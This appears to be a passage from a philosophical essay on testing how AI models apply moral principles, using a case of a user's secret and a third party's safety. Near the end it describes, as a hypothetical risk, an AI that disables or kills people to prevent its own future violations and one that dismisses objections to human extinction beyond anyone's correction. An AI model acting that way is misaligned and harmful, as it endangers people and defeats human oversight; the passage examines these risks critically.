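Written principles also leave many choices unsettled. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the data used to teach models which answers are better. He argues that many of the resulting choices appear only in the responses a model gives in use, so tests on other responses can miss important failures. An assistant's judgment of someone else's account of Nadia's case may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do with her secret.

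Its behaviour in a few ordinary cases may not tell us much more. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers a system that gives a harm twice the weight of an equal benefit. Such a system would count Nadia's loss as 12, which is more than 9 or 8, and would still reveal the danger to Tom's life. In every column of the table, it would therefore give the same answer as the assistant that compares principles, without considering what anyone could object to. D'Alessandro notes that such a theory looks more like consequentialism the closer it comes to weighting harms and benefits equally.

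A better test would keep the harm the same and change Nadia's grounds for complaint. Suppose that in one conversation she asks the assistant to keep her resignation secret, and in another she says it may tell anyone who would find the news useful, although she knows that this will harm her just as much. A system that only weighs harms should treat the two conversations alike, whereas one that responds to what Nadia could object to should keep the secret in the first but could tell Tom in the second. The stories that Levine and colleagues used vary the rule, the harm, the benefit and who receives it, but they don't vary consent while keeping the harm the same.

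We could also test whether the assistant would betray Nadia to stop five other assistants from betraying their users. If it would, it is probably treating betrayals as bad outcomes to be minimised. D'Alessandro describes a much more alarming version of this attitude, in which a contractualist AI that aimed above all to minimise its own future violations might disable or even kill people now to stop them from using it to commit more.

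He also thinks the safety of a contractualist AI depends on which objections it considers reasonable. Some philosophers argue that having children is wrong because it exposes them to serious harm without their consent. An AI that was certain of this might dismiss people's objections to human extinction as irrational. Scanlon could say that the AI had misjudged people's reasons, since being certain of a principle doesn't make it unreasonable for others to reject it. But this reply would be of little use if nobody could correct the system. Telling the AI to consider only reasonable objections wouldn't help either, because it would think it was already doing so.
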